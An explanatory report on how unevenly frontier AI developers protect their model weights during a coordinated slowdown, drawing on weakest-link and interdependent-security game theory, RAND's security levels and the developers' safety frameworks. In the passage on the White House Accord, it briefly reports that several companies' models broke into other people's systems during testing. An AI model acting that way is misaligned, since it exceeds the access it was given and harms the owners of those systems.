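# Weakest-link security when several AI developers slow down together

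## What does a coordinated slowdown have to protect, and from whom?

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement by several AI developers to limit how fast they make their models more capable. Campaigners called for something similar as early as 2023, and the heads of the largest AI companies began calling for it in 2026. A slowdown can fail because a participant cheats, which is the usual worry, or because someone steals from a participant who is following the agreement.

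Suppose three frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable models of their time, agree on a capability ceiling under which, for a while, none of them will build anything stronger than the model it already has. Their models are about equally good. Two of the companies guard theirs well, but thieves break into the third and copy its model for an outsider, meaning any state, company or group that the slowdown does not bind. The outsider now has a model about as capable as any of the three developers' models, and no promise stops it from building a stronger one. The other two companies kept their own models secure, but this made no difference to the result.

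Suppose the outsider is nine months behind the coalition (the developers taking part), and the coalition plans to hold its ceiling for six months. Without a theft, the outsider is still three months short of the ceiling when the coalition resumes advancing. If it steals a model at the end of the first month and can make full use of it, it catches up immediately and is free to advance for the five months that the coalition remains at the ceiling.

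The size of the real lead therefore matters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, treats it as the upper limit on any slowdown among democratic countries. He warned that Chinese projects will pull ahead if US companies slow down by more than their lead (quoted in Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). He later put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The blogger thezvi thinks it is larger (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On either view, a theft uses up the lead without producing any safety work.

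### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and modify it. The US research organisation RAND (2024) centred its study of AI security on weights because they are the end product of all the expensive inputs: data, computing power and improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids that cost but, according to RAND, still needs computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is its structure before training begins. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

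A page or so of text costs half a cent, but an outsider who wants to run thousands of copies around the clock, or train a successor, needs data centres, skilled staff and months of time. Anthropic, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. The company campaigns for export controls, so the claim supports its case. If the claim is right, a Chinese developer with stolen weights would have a finished model straight away but would face much the same shortage when building the next one.

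Training methods and research results are targets too, alongside weights. Training methods consist of the architecture, the choice and preparation of data, and the procedures that turn computing power into a capable model. Research results are what a developer has learned from its experiments, including the ones that failed. Both are harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, whereas an architecture, as RAND points out, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Many more employees also need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. RAND's study did not cover how to protect such secrets.

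Stolen weights bring an outsider up to the slowdown's ceiling on models, but stolen methods can help it train past that ceiling if it has the computing power. The ceiling also doesn't stop developers from improving their methods. When Anthropic postponed training its next large model in November 2026, Amodei acknowledged that the company was continuing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A coalition whose members do this has more worth stealing at the end of its slowdown than at the beginning, even if nobody has trained a larger model.

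A coalition's exposure therefore depends on how likely an outsider is to obtain something from it and how far that would advance the outsider. The advance depends on who the outsider is, since a criminal gang with stolen weights and rented computers can misuse a model, while a state-backed developer with its own data centres can use it to develop further models.

### Theft, distillation and open release

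Capability can also leave a developer without a break-in. Theft here means taking weights, methods or results without permission, whether by an outside intruder or an employee. Distillation means asking a stronger model a great many questions and training another model on its answers, which passes on part of the capability without access to the weights. Open release means a developer chooses to publish its weights for anyone to download.

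In February 2026, according to the news digest TokenFeed, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, saying they had generated over 16 million interactions with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure traffic, not how much capability the three companies gained from it.

In written testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) noted that intrusions and insiders, as well as distillation, give Chinese companies possible routes to models, algorithmic secrets and training data. She warned that some ways of fighting distillation could backfire by drawing resources away from those other threats. She favoured measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

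A security agreement would have to treat the three separately. Members can promise one another stronger protection against theft. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the distiller uses the same service as paying customers. To prevent it, developers can check who their customers are, watch for suspicious use, or keep the model off the market. Outsiders cannot query a model that stays inside the company, so a coalition that withholds its best models from release prevents most distillation and leaves theft as the main danger.

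If one of three developers at the same ceiling publishes its model's weights, every outsider can get them without breaching anyone's security. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. A coalition that wants to prevent this therefore has to agree on what its members may publish, in addition to any security standards. An accidental leak has the same effect as publication. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

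### Five levels of attacker

People in the field mostly use the scale from the same RAND report to describe how well a developer guards its weights. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that its protections should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
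| SL4 | Leading state-grade hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in operations they give top priority |

The word "probably" belongs in the definition because no level guarantees protection. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier developers and six government specialists. Its estimates of which attackers can carry out which kinds of attack are rounded averages of expert opinion, and the interviewees sometimes disagreed sharply. RAND also treats its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum. A developer at SL3 therefore has some protection against a state, and a state could still breach one at SL5 (the level for which the later SL5 Standard sets detailed requirements).

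Still, the bottom two rows of the scale are the relevant ones here, because the outsider that Amodei and most other advocates of a slowdown have in mind is China. A coalition could bring every member to SL3 and keep out every criminal gang, yet remain vulnerable to China, whose progress limits how long the coalition can wait.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research if needed. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories, and shows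 that some signatories agreed on little. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, brought the heads of the companies into the discussion and proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. By pacing, Amodei meant taking enough time to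 make models safe and to let third parties confirm it, and he explicitly said he did not mean a halt to training.

Berkowitz recounts that the replies arrived within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know the essay was an attempt at regulatory capture. A few days later, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Donald Trump.

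Trump refused to legislate. He has argued that China could close the gap and that strict rules would slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Instead, he offered a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. None of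 the four layers limits how fast the signatories develop AI.

The four layers also do not cover the theft of weights. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment by each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That commitment is sensible after a summer in which several companies' models broke into other people's systems during testing, but it does not address people breaking into the companies' own systems. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could take up the protection of weights at those meetings if they chose.

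On 30 November two further proposals appeared within hours of each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The essay does not settle who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them, as Diario TI pointed out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Its thresholds also leave a gap for a coalition worried about theft. They concern what models can do and whether people can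 still supervise them, so a developer could pass every test and still protect its weights poorly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor, and a power to block training or use when capabilities outrun protections. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on its own. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei claims. UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, and that it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

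Both of his essays mention theft. According to The Indian Express, the first called for protecting model weights and for stronger measures against distillation. According to InfoCom, the second called for the same measures and for protecting confidential algorithmic knowledge. Both accounts present these measures, along with export controls on chips, as ways to preserve the American lead over China. This treats the protection of weights as a matter of national policy and leaves open what companies that slow down together owe one another. The blocking power he proposes comes closest to a shared rule, since a regulator could stop a training run because of poor security. InfoCom does not report what level of protection would be enough.

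No agreement to slow down existed by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that the eleven weeks since the September essay had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. Hassabis had endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI, and Sacks had repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Competition law is a further difficulty, since rivals who agree to hold back a product invite scrutiny. Amodei had conceded in September that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and in November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) addressed the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The slowing so far had been unilateral, with each company pausing or delaying its own work for its own reasons.

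In November, Amodei made a weakest-link argument about companies' conduct. He welcomed the White House Accord and, according to InfoCom, argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. This was part of his case for putting the rules into law. A company that keeps all its commitments but loses its model weights could do comparable damage.

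## When is a group only as secure as its weakest member?

Whether a coalition can stay secure after its weakest member fails depends on how its members' separate efforts combine, a question economists have worked on since the 1980s.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists came to this question through public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including people who contributed nothing. They usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, which fits a search for a single prize that any member might find.

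Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city under attack. If the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work, he calls this total effort. If the wall varies in height, the attackers come over at the lowest point, so the city's security depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters, and this is the best-shot case.

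The rule affects how much work people are willing to do. Under total effort, the builder with the most to gain relative to his costs does all the work and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free ride in this way, because a builder who neglects his own stretch lowers the wall for himself too. Hirshleifer therefore expected groups to fall less far short of the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and furthest short under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction on people and found strong support for it.

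But nobody has a reason to build higher than the lowest stretch either. If everyone else stops at two metres, a third metre is wasted work. The builders can therefore settle at any height up to the one the least keen builder prefers, and Varian concludes that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system. Group size makes no difference if all the members have the same costs, but if costs differ, each additional member may be the one for whom security is most expensive, so reliability falls as the group grows.

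A group stuck at two metres has ways to build higher. In Varian's model, the builders reach the best of the possible heights if they act in turn and can see one another's work, because each knows that the next will match him as far as it suits them both. A legal standard of care can also give everyone a height to aim for, if a builder who falls short has to pay for the damage to the other. Both remedies are harder to use when members know little about one another. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link groups whose members do not know one another's costs, and found that even the best outcome the members could settle on was inefficient. Competing companies are likely to be such a group.

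### Two firms and a contagious risk

The builders in Varian's model share one wall, but AI developers each have their own, and a breach in one hurts the others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this kind of problem, with airline baggage as its main case. In 1988 terrorists in Malta checked a bag containing a bomb onto an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again in London, where it went onto Pan Am flight 103. According to Heal and Kunreuther's *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, neither airport inspected the bag because each assumed it had been inspected at the start.

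The simplest version of their model has two identical firms. Each decides whether to pay a cost c for security. A firm that does not pay has a probability p of bringing a loss L on itself, while security removes that risk completely. An unprotected firm also endangers its neighbour. With probability q it passes the danger on, and the neighbour then suffers the loss L even if it has paid for security of its own. The authors call this contagion. What a firm can expect to pay depends on both decisions:

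| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | c | c + qL |
| This firm does not invest | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) is there because the loss can happen only once, so the neighbour adds no further danger if the firm has already destroyed itself.

If the other firm invests, security is worth buying when c < pL, just as it would be for a firm on its own. If the other firm does not invest, the expected cost is c + qL with security and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. Subtracting qL from both shows that security is worth buying only when c < pL − pqL, or c < p(1 − q)L. This condition is stricter because a firm that has paid for security may still suffer the loss through the other firm.

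Suppose that L = 1,000, p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and c = 90. If one firm invests in security, investing costs the other 90 and not investing has an expected cost of 100, so it invests too. If one firm doesn't invest, the other's expected cost is 290 with security and 280 without, so it doesn't invest either. Both investing and neither investing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The firms can remain unprotected at an expected cost of 280 each, even though both would be safe if each paid 90.

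The result depends on the price of security. Below 80, each firm invests regardless of what the other does. Between 80 and 100, there are two stable outcomes and the problem is trust, since each firm would invest if it were sure the other would. Between 100 and 280, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not investing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both invested. Kunreuther and Heal point out that liability would change the calculation. A firm that had to pay for the harm it passed on would invest at any cost below (p + q)L, which is 300 here.

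This analysis assumes that a firm's own security cannot stop contagion, which is too pessimistic for many kinds of computer security. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) therefore adds a term for the share of risk passed on by others that a firm's protections fail to block. The original assumption still fits a coalition of AI developers, where that share is nearly 100% because securing one developer's model does not undo the theft of another's.

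The model also assumes that a second loss adds nothing to the first. This is roughly right if the members' AI models are equally good, since an outsider with one gains little from another, but wrong if the second is much better. A developer that loses its own weights also loses trade secrets, on top of whatever the coalition loses, so it has stronger private reasons to protect itself than the model assumes. The assumption that security removes all direct risk is plainly false for AI, and RAND acknowledges this by using "probably" in its definitions of security levels.

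A bomb destroys one plane, so the danger to any one airline is diluted as the number of airlines rises. A computer virus can damage every machine on the network. A stolen model is more like the virus, since every member loses its lead over the outsider. Kunreuther and Heal show that, in the virus case, a firm surrounded by unprotected neighbours will invest only if c < p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L, where n is the number of firms. With p and q both at 0.1 and L still at 1,000, the most that security is worth to such a firm is 90 in a group of two, about 66 in a group of five and about 39 in a group of ten, and it approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

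*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this result to derive a theorem on underinvestment in security where AI agents work in finance.

### Tipping

When a bad outcome and a good one are both stable, a change by one firm can sometimes move every firm from the bad one to the good one, which is called tipping. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) describes three airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 in a bombing. Two of them have a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of their own planes, and security would cost each of them 85. The third is far more likely to pass a bomb on to another airline. When none of the three has security, it is worth only 71.25 to each of the first two, so neither buys it. If the third airline begins screening bags, perhaps because a regulator pressures it, the value of security to each of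 the others rises to 90 and both buy it.

Sometimes firms follow one at a time. If security costs one of those two airlines 95 instead of 85, it will not invest just because the third airline has. But the airline with the cost of 85 still will. Once both have security, the airline with the cost of 95 no longer faces any contagion, so security is worth the full 100 to it and it invests too. Heal and Kunreuther call such a sequence a cascade.

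A government or an industry body may therefore not need to persuade everyone. The most important airlines to persuade are those whose change of mind would lead the rest to follow. If an unprotected firm is equally likely to harm each of the others, these are the firms that do the most harm by staying unprotected. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, add that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to win over. In a coalition whose models are all equally good, the first developer to persuade would be the one most likely to have its model stolen, because a theft from any member would do the others the same harm.

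Tipping has no effect on a firm that would refuse to invest in security whatever the others did. In the two-firm example, this is any firm for which security costs more than 100. An AI developer could easily be in this position with protection against state hackers, which is expensive and gives much of its benefit to other companies. Getting such a firm to invest takes a fine, a subsidy, liability or a binding agreement. A binding agreement doesn't necessarily need an international authority to enforce it. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can design self-enforcing arrangements that leave everyone better off than separate decisions would, including for goods that depend mostly, though not entirely, on the smallest contributions.

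### Three developers, with invented numbers

How much a member's neglect of security harms the coalition depends on the chance of a theft and on what the thief gets. The chance is hard to estimate from past cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The probabilities below are therefore invented, as are the values of the models.

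A coalition that loses out whenever any member's model is stolen is less secure than its weakest member. Suppose developers A and B each have a 5% chance of having their model stolen in any year, and C has a 30% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all three avoid theft is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 63.2%, so the chance of at least one theft is 36.8%, which is higher than C's 30%. Even if all three were at 5%, the coalition would face a 14.3% chance of at least one theft, nearly three times the risk of any one member.

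The coalition must now choose between helping C reach the same 5% as the others and letting A and B go from 5% to 1%. Helping C cuts the chance of a theft from 36.8% to 14.3%, while improving A and B cuts it only to 31.4%. If every theft does equal harm, helping C is clearly better.

But some thefts may do more harm than others. Suppose A's model would advance the thief by 12 months, B's by 10 and C's by 3, and that if the thief steals several models, only the best one counts. A's model contributes 0.05 × 12 = 0.60 months to the thief's expected gain. B's matters only in years when A's is safe, so it contributes 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.48 months. C's matters only when both others are safe, so it contributes 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 3 = 0.81 months. The total is 1.89 months.

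| | Chance of at least one theft | Expected gain if the models are worth 12, 10 and 3 months | Expected gain if all are worth 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 36.8% | 1.89 months | 4.4 months |
| C improves to 5% | 14.3% | 1.21 months | 1.7 months |
| A and B improve to 1% | 31.4% | 1.10 months | 3.8 months |

When the members' models are unequal, the coalition does slightly better by protecting A and B than by protecting C, even though C is the weakest member and six times as likely to lose its model. This is because a thief who breaks into C usually gets a model of modest value.

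A common capability ceiling reverses this. Suppose the agreement stops A where it is, at 12 months, and allows B and C to keep working until they reach the same level. Once they have done so, C's model is worth as much to a thief as A's. Improving C now cuts the expected gain from 4.4 months to 1.7, while improving A and B leaves it at 3.8. The weakest-link claim holds when the members' models are similar, and a common ceiling makes them similar. (An agreement that froze every developer at its own current level would preserve the differences between them.)

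The ceiling also raises the thief's expected gain from 1.89 months to 4.4, even though no one's security gets worse. The increase comes from C, which now has something much more valuable to steal but the same poor defences.

The models don't have to be equal for this to happen. If A's model stays worth 12 months and B's 10 while the value of C's rises from 3, helping C becomes the better choice once its model is worth about three and a half months. A coalition could reach that point early in a slowdown, long before its weakest member has caught up.

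The size of the security gap also matters. If C's chance of a theft is 10% instead of 30%, and all three models are worth 12 months, the coalition's risk starts at 18.8%. Bringing C to 5% lowers it to 14.3%, but bringing A and B from 5% to 1% lowers it to 11.8%. Because C is only a little weaker than the others, large improvements at both A and B reduce the risk more than a small improvement at C. This comparison ignores cost. Getting from 10% to 5% may take only good professional practice, whereas getting from 5% to 1% could mean defending against a state, so a coalition with a limited budget might still begin with C.

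Most real groups are probably between a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link, and a rope, whose strands add their strength together. Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to his original paper, describes these intermediate cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and weighting each one. Equal weights give the ordinary sum. Putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the pure weakest-link rule, X = min xᵢ, where X is what the group gets and xᵢ is what member i provides. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) uses "weaker-link" for a broader class of situations, with the pure rule as the extreme case. A ceiling moves a coalition with uneven security towards that extreme.

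### If the thefts are not independent

The example multiplied the probabilities together, which assumes that a theft from A doesn't change the chance of a theft from C. In practice, thefts may cluster, because one intelligence service may target all three developers in the same year or because the developers may rely on the same supplier.

When the models are equally good, helping C lowers the chance of a theft more than helping A and B does, however the thefts are related. If each developer's own risk stays as it was and thefts coincide as often as possible, so that C loses its model whenever A or B does, the chance of at least one theft is 30%. If no two thefts ever happen in the same year, it is 40%. Independence gives a figure between the two. Lowering C's risk to 5% changes the range to 5% to 15%, while lowering A's and B's risks to 1% each changes it to 30% to 32%.

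When the models are unequal, the narrow advantage of protecting the leaders first is more fragile, because it depends on thefts being largely independent. If thefts coincide as often as possible, improving C's security lowers the thief's expected gain to 0.6 months, while improving A's and B's lowers it only to 0.99.

These figures assume that C can reduce its risk to 5%. It cannot do that alone if most of its risk comes from something it shares with the others, such as a common supplier.

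### If the thief chooses the target

Attackers can also choose targets by how well they are protected. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar looking at a street of identical houses. A household that puts up a sign for its alarm protects itself but makes its neighbours more likely victims. Heal and Kunreuther extend their airline model to include attackers who move on to unprotected targets. They conclude that firms become more willing to invest in this case, because staying unprotected grows more dangerous as others improve. This also makes tipping easier.

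Suppose the thief in the three-developer example makes only one attempt a year and picks the target with the highest expected gain. If all three models are worth 12 months, the coalition is exactly as secure as its weakest member. The thief chooses C, so the coalition's risk is C's 30%. Improving security at A and B doesn't change that risk, but improving it at C lowers the risk to 5%.

Even with models worth 12, 10 and 3 months, the thief prefers C, where the expected gain is 0.9 months, compared with 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B. Improving C's security sends the thief to A and lowers the gain to 0.6, while improving security at A and B again achieves nothing. The thief would choose A instead only if C's model were worth less than two months. The weakest-link claim is therefore stronger when the thief chooses carefully, provided the weakest member has something worth taking.

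The same behaviour can lead developers to spend too much on security. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models several defenders facing an attacker who observes their protections and strikes the least protected target. When the targets were independent, each defender mainly tried to avoid being the easiest one, and the defenders protected their targets much more than was best for the group. This is the opposite of Kunreuther and Heal's result, because their firms suffer from one another's losses, whereas a defender with an independent target loses nothing when the attacker strikes someone else.

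Lou and colleagues then combined the two effects in simulated networks, including models of real power grids. Where damage spread easily and a moderate number of defenders shared the network, they invested significantly too little. Where it spread less easily, splitting the network among more defenders pushed them towards investing too much. A coalition under a ceiling has the features of the network in which damage spreads easily, because a theft from any member undoes the restraint of all of them. That makes too little security the more likely problem, although power grids are only a rough guide to a handful of AI companies. (With a very large number of defenders, even the strongly connected networks came close to the ideal level, so the relationship is not a simple one.)

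Thieves probably don't know which target is easiest. Alarms and baggage checks are often visible, but much of a developer's security is not. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. It deters theft in general because any car might have one, so other car owners receive most of the benefit. An earlier study they cite found that the buyer gets less than a tenth of it. Hidden security at one developer might similarly help the rest of the coalition but give that developer less reason to pay for it.

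A state can also attack more than once. Lou and colleagues allow the attacker only one attack. Chan and colleagues do the same, partly because the calculations would otherwise become unmanageable. A well-funded intelligence service can target three companies at once and try again the following year, so its behaviour will be closer to the original calculation, in which each developer faces a separate risk.

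An attacker can also decide how hard to try. In Varian's account, attackers and defenders each weigh the cost of effort against the value of winning. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If it costs the attacker less, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker still keeps attacking. When a ceiling raises the value of C's model from 3 months to 12, a successful theft becomes worth four times as much. The example left C's risk at 30%, but an outsider with more to gain would probably try harder, so the expected gain of 4.4 months may be too low.

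Raising the weakest member's security to the others' level does little good against a strong enough outsider. Suppose a determined state has a 60% chance of stealing A's model in a given year, 60% for B's and 90% for C's. Its chance of getting at least one model is 98.4%. If C catches up with the others, that chance is still 93.6%. The coalition would have to improve all three, and how much it could gain by starting with C depends on how secure its best-protected members already are.

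## How uneven is security among the leading developers?

In a 186-page report on the risks of its models, published in August 2026, Anthropic does not claim that it could keep out a determined state, and it says that no other frontier developer could either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document published on ai.rud.is, Anthropic intends its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) and corporate spies. It does not count on stopping sophisticated insiders, or states that use new kinds of attack.

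Any differences between the leading developers therefore lie further down RAND's scale. Most of what outsiders know about these differences comes from frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and what protections it will add once a model has them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most efforts of this kind remain voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, also covers 12 developers. It includes Meta, but not the Chinese companies or Mistral, the leading French developer.

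Many Chinese models need little protection against weight theft, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights. If one of these companies joined a coalition and withheld a model's weights, the other members would have very little public information about how well it could protect them.

Anthropic and Google revised their frameworks in 2026. The rows for OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta describe frameworks from 2025, which those companies may have changed since.

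| Developer | Attackers it means to stop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using new kinds of attack |
| Google DeepMind | For most dangerous capabilities, insiders and well-resourced groups outside government | States, until a model can fully automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Names none | Does not say |
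| Microsoft | For high-risk models, most cybercrime groups and insiders | Says that protecting the riskiest models needs further work |
| xAI | Motivated attackers outside government | States |
| Meta | Names none | Promises protection for the riskiest models only as far as it is feasible and commercially practicable |

The monitoring site AI Lab Watch analysed the policies of 2025 and found OpenAI's "High" security standard so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company met it. The site's author thought the measures sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had promised a stricter "Critical" standard but had not yet written it.

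### Protection against a different danger

Anthropic's current level of protection, ASL-3, resembles RAND's SL3 but excludes many of the insiders whom SL3 covers. According to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), ASL-3 at first excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude insiders who were either. AI Lab Watch thinks the exception probably covers many employees, and points out that a company vulnerable to many of its employees is also vulnerable to anyone who can hack one of them. The site suspects that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version.

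Anthropic gives another reason in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was concerned that large numbers of people would get help with chemical or biological weapons from a model without effective safeguards. This is more likely to result from someone finding a reliable way around the safeguards than from someone stealing the weights, which relatively few employees could do.

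This argument is reasonable for weapons, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown. One stolen copy held by a foreign government may add little to the number of amateurs with access to an unguarded model, but it could erase a coalition's lead.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on similar reasoning. For models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company recommends its own SL2+ level, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2. It argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled at stealing one. It recommends the same level for models that are good at cyberattacks. It concedes that well-resourced states might want these models, but expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the harm, so that stronger security would not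 justify the lost innovation.

DeepMind reserves its higher security levels for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 once AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with its historical rate, and SL4 once a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost. It recommends SL4 because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly reach far more powerful ones, which is close to the concern a coalition would have.

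Anthropic wants the industry to reach SL4 sooner. It recommends roughly that level once automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress and looks likely to speed it up further, or once a model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological weapon. DeepMind has no equivalent of the second threshold, and it thinks SL3 is enough for a model that only accelerates research. It expects the acceleration to come from many models working within a company's own systems, so the weights alone will be worth less to a thief.

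Two members of a coalition could therefore have equally capable models and follow their own frameworks in good faith, yet prepare for different attackers. DeepMind also describes its security levels as the minimum the whole field should apply and says its own protections may often exceed them, so the framework does not show how well Google protects its models today.

### Promises that depend on rivals

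DeepMind and Anthropic have both applied the weakest-link argument to themselves. DeepMind writes that its recommended security levels will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them", and says the field must take on SL4 as a whole. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

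Under DeepMind's framework, the company can accept a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. This resembles Varian's wall, where nobody has a reason to build higher than the lowest stretch. If every developer had such a clause, each could point to the others to justify leaving its own security unchanged.

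DeepMind also allows lower security when a model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection. This exception is easier to defend, since anyone can download an equivalent model.

In their 2025 policies, as AI Lab Watch quotes them, OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that a rival had done so, then lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation, and it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

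Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the industry, which includes SL4. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it could not put the required protections in place, but did not weaken any protection it already had. Regardless of what others do, Anthropic promises ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It also promises complete logs of its critical development work, which AI would search for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. It had started the research projects by April 2026.

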